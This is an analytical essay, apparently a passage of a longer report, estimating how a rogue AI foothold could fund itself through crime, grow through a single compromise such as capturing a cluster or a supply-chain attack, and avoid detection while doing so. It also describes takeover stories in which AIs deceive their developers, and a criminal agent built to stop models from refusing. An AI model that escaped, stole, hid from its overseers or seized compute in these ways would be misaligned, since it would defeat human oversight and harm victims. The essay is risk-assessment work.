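Ransomware gangs lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that they took in $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the $892 million of 2024, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. Claimed attacks rose by 50% over the same period, so the average income per claimed attack fell by almost 40%. The proportion of victims who paid dropped from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The small fall in total income may disappear as Chainalysis traces more payments, since its estimate for 2024 was originally $813 million and later rose to $892 million.

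Fraud brings in far more. Victims reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of this to fake investments and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. These losses are spread across many criminals and are an imperfect measure of their income. For example, ransomware victims reported losses of only $32.3 million, which the FBI considers too low, according to Security Point Break (2026).

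Investigators attribute more illicit income to North Korea than to any other single actor. Its hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59% of the total stolen that year, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). About $1.5 billion of that came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February. The hackers stole another $577 million in the first four months of 2026, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026).

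Then in October they stole $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts their 2026 total at $7.4 billion by the end of October, so this theft accounts for 86% of it.

### How much they keep

The Binance theft shows *k* unusually clearly. Within weeks, companies that issue digital currencies and the security council of the Arbitrum blockchain had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, or 42% of the haul. Many of the frozen coins were stablecoins, which track an ordinary currency such as the dollar and whose issuers can block individual holders. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies that can't be frozen this way because they have no issuer.

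Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. US authorities first obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. The government then typically files a forfeiture claim and a judge decides who is entitled to the money, as Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the department filed such a claim for over $1.1 billion on 23 November. The thieves lose the frozen money whether or not its owner gets it back, so they can keep at most 58%.

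Launderers then take a share of the money. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) cites a researcher who tracks the hackers and says they usually pass stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers took a fifth, an invented figure, the thieves would end up with 46%, close to the half in the example above. Thieves have many launderers to choose from. *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks.

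Criminals probably keep more of what they steal when the crime is less conspicuous. An FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion at stake in its 2025 cases. But it handled only 3,900 incidents, and the money it froze equals about 3% of all reported losses. A rogue AI that stole small sums from many people might therefore keep most of the money, whereas investigators around the world would trace the coins if it emptied a cryptocurrency exchange.

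### Whether criminals compound

If criminals reinvested their income at the rates in the table, a few successful gangs would by now hold enormous resources. Ransomware income data show no sign of this. One reason is that people have other uses for money. Internal chats leaked in 2022 describe Conti, then one of the biggest ransomware groups, as a business with dozens of salaried programmers, negotiators and other staff. A rogue AI could do that work itself and spend the money on chips instead.

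The other reason, which would also apply to an AI, is that reinvesting stolen money doesn't make victims more willing to pay. Ransomware gangs often buy their way into a company from "initial access brokers", hackers who break in and sell the entry point. The Record reports that Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to these brokers, which is less than 2% of ransomware income and no more than in previous years. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If a lack of money to buy access had been holding the gangs back, this drop should have raised their income. Income stayed flat because fewer victims were willing to pay. In the formula, *y* falls as the criminals expand, which is a case of diminishing returns to size.

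Sanctions and the takedown of criminal hosting services have also made attacks more expensive to carry out, according to Chainalysis, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable*. It is unclear how much of the fall in payment rates is due to the police. Takedowns also may not last. In 2021 authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread piece of malware, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

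North Korea's income from theft has grown, mostly because the thefts have become larger. The average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from about $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). Analysts and US officials think the proceeds mainly fund nuclear weapons, missiles and conventional forces, though the state also invests in its hackers, selecting gifted students for three to five years of specialised training. The Binance theft was equivalent to 22% of the country's economic output in 2025, and a hacking programme could hardly absorb that much. Five thefts, including Bybit and Binance, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen since 2017, so the income seems too uneven to be the product of steady reinvestment.

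Stolen access seems to compound better than stolen money. In a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer, North Korean hackers invite a target to a video meeting from the account of someone the target knows. On the call, they play recordings of earlier victims, fake a technical fault and offer a "fix" that installs malware. Then they use the new victim's accounts, chat history and webcam footage to approach that person's contacts. Greig reports that the FBI described the pool of victims and targets as growing exponentially, and the scheme brought in more than $400 million over 18 months. An AI could run far more of these conversations than a team of hackers can.

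### Agents that earn their own keep

Some AI agents already try to cover their own costs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, considers agents built with OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on long tasks. The text that makes one of these agents distinct takes up about 50 kilobytes. To copy itself, an agent needs only a cheap server and access to a model that somebody else runs.

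Such agents have tried prediction markets, gig work, job applications and launching their own cryptocurrencies. Many attempts fail and some succeed, though according to the essay, hype makes the successes hard to verify. People are involved at most stages. An owner creates the agent and may give it a credit card or leave a browser logged in to a payment account. Some enthusiasts also want to release self-funding agents.

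This kind of agent has a very low *p* in the loop, so it could survive on a small income. Companies can easily block a credit card, but according to the essay, cryptocurrency will probably be harder to cut off, since an agent can move to a new token. The agent is vulnerable because it owns no chips. A model provider that recognises the agent can refuse to serve it, and the agent must then find another provider or pay for hardware to run an open-weight model. A thousand such agents would add little to the computing power under rogue control.

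Criminals can also steal computing power directly. "LLMjacking" means using somebody else's access to a language model, through stolen passwords or a server left open to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bill can reach $100,000 within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. At the rent assumed above, that would pay for about 55 chips for a month. But a bill that large also alerts the victim, so each theft is likely to be short.

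In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec discovered an agent designed to run on stolen access to AI models. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their complete instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a plan in which a hijacked model would take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The model would scan the internet for targets, break in, steal passwords, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. The instructions came with about 74 tools.

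A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installs mining software. Markovic (2026) adds in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the script seemed meant for servers that manage cameras. Such machines may earn a little by mining but are unlikely to have chips that can run a large language model.

Human criminals built this agent, chose its goals and wrote the text meant to keep commercial models from refusing. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so the case doesn't show how often the attacks would have worked or how much money they would have made. But it shows that criminals see a use for an agent that takes computing power from one set of victims and money from another. A rogue AI with the same tools could keep the money for itself.

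### Enough for a foothold, too little for parity

The next table shows how many H100s the largest criminal incomes could rent for a year at $2.50 an hour, and compares that number with the projected world total of 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. It leaves out laundering, seizures and all other costs.

| Income | Amount | Chips for a year | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 37,000 | 0.07% |
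| North Korean thefts, 2025 | $2 billion | 91,000 | 0.2% |
| North Korean thefts, 2026 to October | $7.4 billion | 340,000 | 0.7% |
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 950,000 | 1.9% |
| Cryptocurrency laundered worldwide, 2025 | $82 billion | 3.7 million | 7.5% |

Crime could clearly pay for a foothold large enough to worry about. The 500-chip foothold in earlier examples, 1 part in 100,000, costs $11 million a year. If it gets 40 cents' worth of computing power for each dollar it steals, it must steal about $27 million a year, or 3% of what ransomware gangs took in 2025. At the same rate, a 10,000-chip foothold must steal about $550 million a year, slightly less than North Korea stole in the first four months of 2026. One median ransom, before deducting any costs, would rent 33 chips for a month, and each chip could run a copy of the smaller Qwen model that spread between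 servers in Palisade's tests.

Reaching parity by renting half of the world's 50 million chips would cost about $550 billion a year, 26 times the total losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Renting even 1% would cost $11 billion a year. If each stolen dollar yielded 40 cents to spend, that would require stealing $27 billion, more than three times North Korea's record haul.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly 500 times that year's ransomware income and 200 times what North Korea stole, and they are spending more in 2026. Not all of this money goes to AI, but the chips it buys last for several years, while the rents in the table cover only one year.

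A foothold that rents computing power must also raise its spending about 2.5-fold a year to keep up with the growth in the world's stock of chips, less whatever it saves as chips get cheaper. If computing power became 30% cheaper each year, the foothold's income would still have to grow by 75% a year. Reported losses to cybercrime grew by 26% in 2025, and ransomware income fell.

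## Single compromises that replace gradual growth

A foothold that can't raise its income by 75% every year might still gain most of its resources in one event. In 2025, the Bybit theft accounted for three quarters of what North Korea's hackers stole. A rogue AI might capture a data centre, or a program that millions of computers run. If that multiplied its holdings by a thousand, the foothold would skip ten doublings, which would otherwise take two and a half years at one doubling every three months. Nobody could predict the jump from the foothold's earlier growth.

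### Success or removal, whichever comes first

A simple model treats the foothold's life as a race between two events. Large successes arrive at a constant rate λ (lambda), and defenders remove the foothold at a constant rate μ (mu). The probability that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(λ + μ)*t*). Adding up the chance of success at every moment gives the probability that success comes first:

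∫₀^∞ λ exp(−(λ + μ)*t*) *dt* = λ/(λ + μ).

Suppose a foothold left alone would have one large success every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 a year. If defenders remove footholds after a month on average, μ is 12 a year, and each foothold's chance of succeeding before removal is 0.2/12.2, or 1.6%. With fifty independent footholds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (12/12.2)⁵⁰, or about 56%.

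| Average time before removal | One foothold succeeds | At least one of fifty succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| a week | 0.4% | 17% |
| a month | 1.6% | 56% |
| six months | 9% | 99% |

When λ is much smaller than μ, the risk depends almost entirely on the total time footholds spend at large. Fifty footholds that last a month each add up to about four years. Halving the number of escapes helps defenders nearly as much as finding each foothold twice as fast.

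Averages are especially misleading here. If 16 in 1,000 footholds multiply their holdings by a thousand and the rest are removed and left with nothing, average holdings grow 16-fold even though more than 98 in 100 footholds disappear.

The 56% figure assumes that the footholds' chances are independent, but copies of one model would probably share its abilities. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.4 for all of them or zero for all of them. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one success falls to 40%.

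A constant λ also means a foothold could succeed on its first day. If each foothold first needed three months of undisturbed preparation, only 5% would last long enough to try, and the chance that any of the fifty succeeded would fall to 4%. The most ambitious attacks on widely used software have needed at least three months.

### How far one point of access has reached

Attackers can reach many organisations at once by tampering with software they all install, which is known as a supply-chain compromise. In 2019, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the software company SolarWinds. They hid a back door in updates to Orion, its program for managing computer networks. SolarWinds began sending out these updates in March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December, while investigating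 the theft of its own hacking tools.

The attackers therefore had about nine months of access, but US officials counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that they went on to exploit, less than 1% of the customers with the back door. Each further intrusion took skilled work and could have exposed the whole operation. A rogue AI with many copies would have plenty of skilled labour, but it would face the same risk of exposure. The acting head of CISA, the US cyber defence agency, expected recovery to take up to 18 months, even though the attackers had entered so few organisations.

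The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more visible damage. Hackers from Russian military intelligence took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to send out malware that spread by itself and irreversibly scrambled the data on computers. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. But the attackers gained no computing power, because the wrecked machines couldn't run anything.

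An attacker nearly gained access to many Linux servers through XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, until the maintainer shared control of the project. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that would have let its owner run commands on those servers. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in took half a second longer than it should and traced the delay to XZ. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run, and as far as anyone knows the attacker gained nothing from it.

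An accident provides the best measure of how far a single update can reach. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took about ten days to restore nearly all of those affected.

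An attacker in control of that update channel could have run programs on those machines instead of crashing them. Suppose a typical office computer has a thousandth of the computing power of an H100. All 8.5 million would then equal 8,500 H100s, or 0.02% of the projected world total of 50 million. That is 17 times the 500-chip foothold in earlier examples, but it would be spread across machines too small to run a capable model. A rogue AI would probably gain more from the passwords and company secrets on them.

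### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, defenders had to fix two flaws in the programming language PHP. Their potential reach was even larger, because PHP runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and PHP's small security team couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Fixing it took ten weeks. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the patches came out on 21 October.

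The largest web hosts had received the patches in advance, but many other operators took their sites down while they installed them. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline, as McElroy reported in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). Closing a site is disruptive, but it immediately prevents attackers from breaking in through it.

The expected wave of mass break-ins had not come by the end of October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the secrecy beforehand, which largely held, and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. The true number is surely higher, since no firm monitors every server. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail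 Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than 22.6 million exposed systems might be affected.

Even a successful attack didn't always give the attacker control. Greig describes a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government, in which the PHP flaw let the attackers run commands on a firewall, but they needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take it over. Attackers who installed data-destroying software on Check Point security gateways in November also had to combine PHP2Shell with another flaw, according to *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (Arghire, 2026).

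The case is only partly reassuring, because Calif's researchers had help from AI, and a rogue model of similar ability could have found the same flaw. If it had done so in August, it would have had ten weeks before most servers could be patched. Some attackers did start before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

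### The AI company's own cluster

Few web servers contain AI chips, so a foothold would gain more computing power by capturing a cluster, a large group of chips wired together to train and run AI. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 3% of the projected world total. Taking it over would multiply a 500-chip foothold's holdings by 3,000. A foothold that doubled every three months would need almost three years to grow that much.

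The operator could still cut the power, so the value of a captured data center depends on how long the foothold can keep it. But a short time would be enough, because Colossus 2 can do as much computing in one day as 500 chips do in eight years. After losing access, the foothold could still keep what it had made, such as a better model or a list of unknown security flaws.

A model running inside its developer's cluster needs fewer steps to gain computing power than one that has escaped, because its weights are already next to the chips they need. Diverting only 1% of Colossus 2 would give it 15,000 chips, 30 times as many as the 500-chip foothold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments at that time, but could not have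 made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog essay, explains why capturing a single cluster might replace gradual growth. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. The essay assumes that a company trains the first human-level AI in about 2036, and estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies might pretend to work for the company while using its servers as a headquarters. From there they could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire property elsewhere.

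The essay addresses the objection that rival companies and governments would also have AI systems. It argues that a balance of power doesn't help if AI systems everywhere coordinate against people. That argument doesn't apply when nearly all AI systems are aligned. The captured copies would then face every other company's AI systems, which would have about 97% of the world's computing power, and they would have to win before the operator switched them off.

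### Jumps in takeover scenarios

Stories about a fast AI takeover usually let the AI gain power through a single compromise instead of gradual growth. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a model called U3 escapes onto the internet unnoticed while other copies keep working at the company that built it. The escaped copies benefit from research done on the company's chips, so they never run short of computing power. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy pays for computing power with a cryptocurrency scheme, then uses one flaw in Linux to take over a billion devices.

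Clippy takes over more than 100 times as many machines as the CrowdStrike update disabled. If each device again had a thousandth of an H100's computing power, together they would equal a million H100s, or 2% of the world's projected stock. Ordinary internet connections are also far slower than the links inside a data centre, which makes it hard to train a large model across so many machines. The story assumes that Clippy invents an extremely efficient way to do this.

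U3 finally wins by releasing engineered pathogens in 30 cities. Halving the majority's resources raises a foothold's share as much as doubling its own. But to reach parity through destruction alone, a foothold with 1 part in 100,000 would have to knock out 99.999% of the majority's computing power. It would also have to keep its own chips running without the people who supply them with electricity and spare parts. Both stories assume advanced robots can do this work, and U3 also vaccinates criminal groups and cults in advance so that they can rebuild industry for it.

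Two other scenarios differ in how strong the AI is when it escapes. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, Google DeepMind's most advanced system escapes, and the company announces the escape immediately. The AI attacks public infrastructure and within days makes demands of the US president. In *AI and Leviathan*, the systems that leak are weak and spread like an early internet worm. Governments and companies restrict access to their networks, and rogue AI remains one problem among many.

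These stories aren't evidence about λ, because the writer decides whether the flaw exists and whether anyone notices in time. They do suggest that a takeover within a year or two would require a single compromise in place of gradual growth, since building up resources from a few rented servers would take the AI too long to fit the plot.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups have sometimes overthrown much larger powers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three such cases to dispute the idea that an actor must become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thought modest advantages in technology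 and strategy probably explained their success, though he stressed that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

Pizarro's first success resembles the capture of a cluster, because it gave him the use of much of the Inca empire's wealth in an afternoon. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his escort and took him prisoner. The empire was so centralised that its subjects went on obeying Atahualpa in captivity, and he had them bring a huge ransom in gold and silver.

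Critics replied that the conquests depended heavily on local allies and disease. The details in Kokotajlo's post support this. When Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of his army. Smallpox had already killed many people on all sides. When the Spanish invaded the Inca empire, it had just been through a civil war that followed the death of its previous emperor, probably also from smallpox.

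Kokotajlo accepted part of this criticism. He added the condition that the society under attack must be in some disarray, but argued that this is common and that an AI might cause it deliberately, for example by starting a pandemic. He thought the key factor was that the conquistadors found local factions willing to help them overthrow the ruling power. The conquistadors later betrayed those allies and took control of the whole region.

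Cortés's allies are the more important point for a contest with an aligned majority. He persuaded a large part of the population to change sides, rather than defeating a united population a hundred times the size of his force. A rogue AI could do the same if it found governments, companies or other AI systems that hoped to use it against their rivals, and the 99% in Christiano's thought experiment would then no longer be united.

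We also can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose them for their success. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, more than Pizarro had, but only four of those who landed with him survived.

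## Whether large holdings can stay hidden

Cortés and Pizarro fought in the open, but a rogue foothold would probably have to hide until it was strong enough to win. A common argument for containment is that it couldn't stay hidden as it grew, because more chips need more electricity, money and helpers, and investigators can notice any of these.

To test this claim, we can use a detection hazard, the rate at which defenders find footholds that are still hidden. Suppose first that the hazard is *hx* per year, where *x* is the number of chips and *h* is a constant. A foothold that starts with *x*₀ chips and grows at rate *r* then reaches size *X* unseen with probability

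exp(−*h*(*X* − *x*₀)/*r*).

On average, defenders find it after it has added *r*/*h* chips, so they find faster growers at a larger size. Now suppose instead that the hazard is a constant *c* per year at any size. The chance of growing from *x* to *X* unseen is then

(*x*/*X*)^(*c*/*r*).

The table applies both versions to a foothold that starts with 500 chips. The hazard rates are invented for illustration. The rising hazard is one per year at 10,000 chips, and the constant hazard is always one per year. The target of 500,000 chips is 1% of the projected world total.

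| Foothold doubles every | Average size when found, rising hazard | Reaches 500,000 unseen, rising hazard | Reaches 500,000 unseen, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 84,000 chips | 0.2% | 44% |
| 3 months | 28,000 chips | under 1 in 10 million | 8% |
| year | 7,400 chips | practically never | 0.005% |

The foothold that doubles monthly takes about seven months to reach the average size at which defenders find it, and the one that doubles every three months takes about 17. Defenders therefore find a fast-growing foothold sooner but have more to remove. The last two columns differ so much that the argument depends almost entirely on how the risk of detection changes with size.

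### Electricity, heat and buildings

An H100 and the equipment around it draw about a kilowatt, so a 500-chip foothold needs about half a megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 needed about 946 megawatts for its computers in September 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power demand of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city, and notes that public satellite images show the transmission lines of factories that use as much.

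Colossus 2 also gets power from its own gas turbines, and Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, detected their exhaust with a NASA satellite. By averaging two weeks of readings at a time, they first found a plume in December 2025. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the amount expected under the site's permit, because most of the turbines lacked the best pollution controls. The method would not have detected emissions at the expected rate. The researchers also knew where to look and had readings from before the turbines arrived.

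Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the physical traces fade as a site gets smaller.

| Chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Similar electricity users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers, unusual on such a small building | roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | thousands of data centres |
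| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | millions of businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. This threshold rests on a single image classifier, which recognised every larger data centre in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

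In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Its heat would be hard to detect in deep or rough water, but building it would require large pressure vessels and specialised cable-laying ships, of which there are only about 60 in the world. Maintaining it would be even harder. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the work about every three hours, and many such faults need a person to unplug or clean a part. Teague and colleagues think an underground or disguised site on land is more likely than one on the seabed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a reactor of the kind used on aircraft carriers could supply a hidden site with up to a few hundred megawatts.

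These studies are about whether a government could hide a data centre from other governments. A rogue AI would be more likely to rent chips in a publicly known data centre, and satellite images don't show who is using the chips. If it diverted chips inside its developer's own cluster, even the electricity bill might not change, because those chips would have been running anyway.

### Sales records, accounts and network traffic

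Chip sales leave a better record than buildings do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings of only 15%. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster, and a high one, since a million chips would cost far more than criminals have been able to pay.

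A sales record also names only the hardware's owner, so investigators need the cloud company's accounts to find out who is renting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a customer could split a large job between several cloud companies to keep each part below the size that the companies must report, much as money launderers split deposits. The companies would find this hard to detect unless they shared information about their customers.

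Scattered chips have to communicate, but their traffic may not reveal them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer with 34 sites and ordinary 100-megabit internet connections could do 10²⁵ operations of useful training within about two years. That takes 544 chips, close to the 500-chip foothold, and provides about half the computing used to train GPT-4.

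Each site would send less than 40 megabits a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry, and encryption would hide the contents. But the scattered chips would waste almost two thirds of their work, so the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster that achieved the same result. The model would also be far behind the frontier, since a gigawatt data centre can put about 300 times as much computing into one model. Rahman's estimates become less certain as the number of sites rises, because most of the underlying experiments used no more than 16 copies of a model.

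*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Rahman considers traffic monitoring a weak defence and prefers tracking chips, because scattered training needs more of them.

Payments may be the hardest trace to avoid. At the rates in the earlier examples, a 10,000-chip foothold funded by theft would have to steal about $550 million a year. Even if its chips stayed hidden, its victims could expose it, and their number or their losses would have to rise as the foothold grew. A foothold that paid its rent through legal work would avoid this problem, but it would still need customers, as well as bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets and names to hold them under.

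### Millions of weak machines

Criminals have kept control of very large numbers of machines for years through botnets, which are networks of infected computers run by one operator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, the botnet 911 S5 took over millions of home computers between 2014 and July 2022, mainly through free privacy software and pirated programs. The infected computers were associated with more than 19 million internet addresses, although one computer may use several addresses over time. The operator allegedly sold access to the computers, which made criminals' traffic appear to come from other people's homes.

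Investigators first looked into the 911 S5 botnet because some of its customers were using stolen credit cards at an online shop for the US military. Police arrested the alleged operator in May 2024, ten years after the botnet began. If the risk of detection had risen in proportion to the number of infected machines, a network that large should not have lasted so long.

Other botnets attracted attention much sooner, apparently more because of what they did than how many machines they had. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices (U.S. Department of Justice, *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, 2026). The operators used them to knock websites offline with floods of traffic, some of which broke records. Akamai (2026), an internet company that helped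 with the operation, describes two of the four, Aisuru and Kimwolf, as a dominant global threat in 2025 and 2026.

Few of these machines would be useful for running a capable AI. Most devices in the 2026 botnets were routers, cameras and video recorders. Home computers are better, but if they match the office computers in the CrowdStrike example, three million of them would equal only 3,000 H100s. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had similar capacity at its peak, performing 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as many as 2,500 H100s.

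Even that total overstates what the machines could do together. If each home computer can spare 8 gigabytes of memory, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from Palisade's tests has to be split across 15 of them, and every token (a word or part of a word) must pass through all 15. With a delay of a tenth of a second per step, a token takes 1.5 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 25 minutes. The AI worm described earlier needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target, so at this speed a single break-in could take days. The computers could work on many answers at once, but no answer would arrive sooner, and an owner who switched off one computer would interrupt them all.

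Training is worse, because the machines must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years by the simplest method. Better methods exchange far less data, and Epoch AI thinks frontier training over the internet is technically feasible. But the largest active network it found had only about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. The methods also become less efficient as the number of sites grows. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one cluster to produce an equally good model.

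A rogue AI would probably get more from a botnet by selling access to it. The operator of 911 S5 allegedly earned $99 million this way in about four and a half years, or $22 million a year. Before laundering costs, that would be enough to rent about 1,000 H100s continuously. The infected computers could also hide who was renting the H100s.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The security firm Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often in routers and similar equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover.

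The overall median includes both ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand payment, and spies, who try never to be noticed. Spies went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false identities, perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI that earns money under an invented name. Intruders using a back door called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so they could no longer tell how those intruders had got in.

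If we treat these figures as medians and assume the risk of detection stays constant, the formula gives the chance that a foothold doubling every three months grows 1,000-fold undetected.

| Median time to discovery | Growth in that time | Chance of growing 1,000-fold unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | practically zero |
| 122 days | 2.5-fold | 0.6% |
| 400 days | 21-fold | 21% |

A foothold that hides as well as an average criminal would barely grow before somebody found it, but one that hides as well as the best spies would have a substantial chance of growing large first. The figures also omit intrusions that nobody has discovered, so they understate how long the best-hidden intruders go unnoticed. But a growing foothold has to keep entering new places, while an intruder in one company can stay still. Discovery in one place might expose only that part or lead investigators to the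 rest.

### Secret state programmes

Governments have hidden very large projects for years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and remained secret from the public for about three years, until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union knew about it earlier because it had spies inside the project. The Soviet Union later concealed a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme's scale.

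Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor in about 2001. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but did not recognise it as a reactor until they obtained photographs from inside in 2007. Israel bombed it that September.

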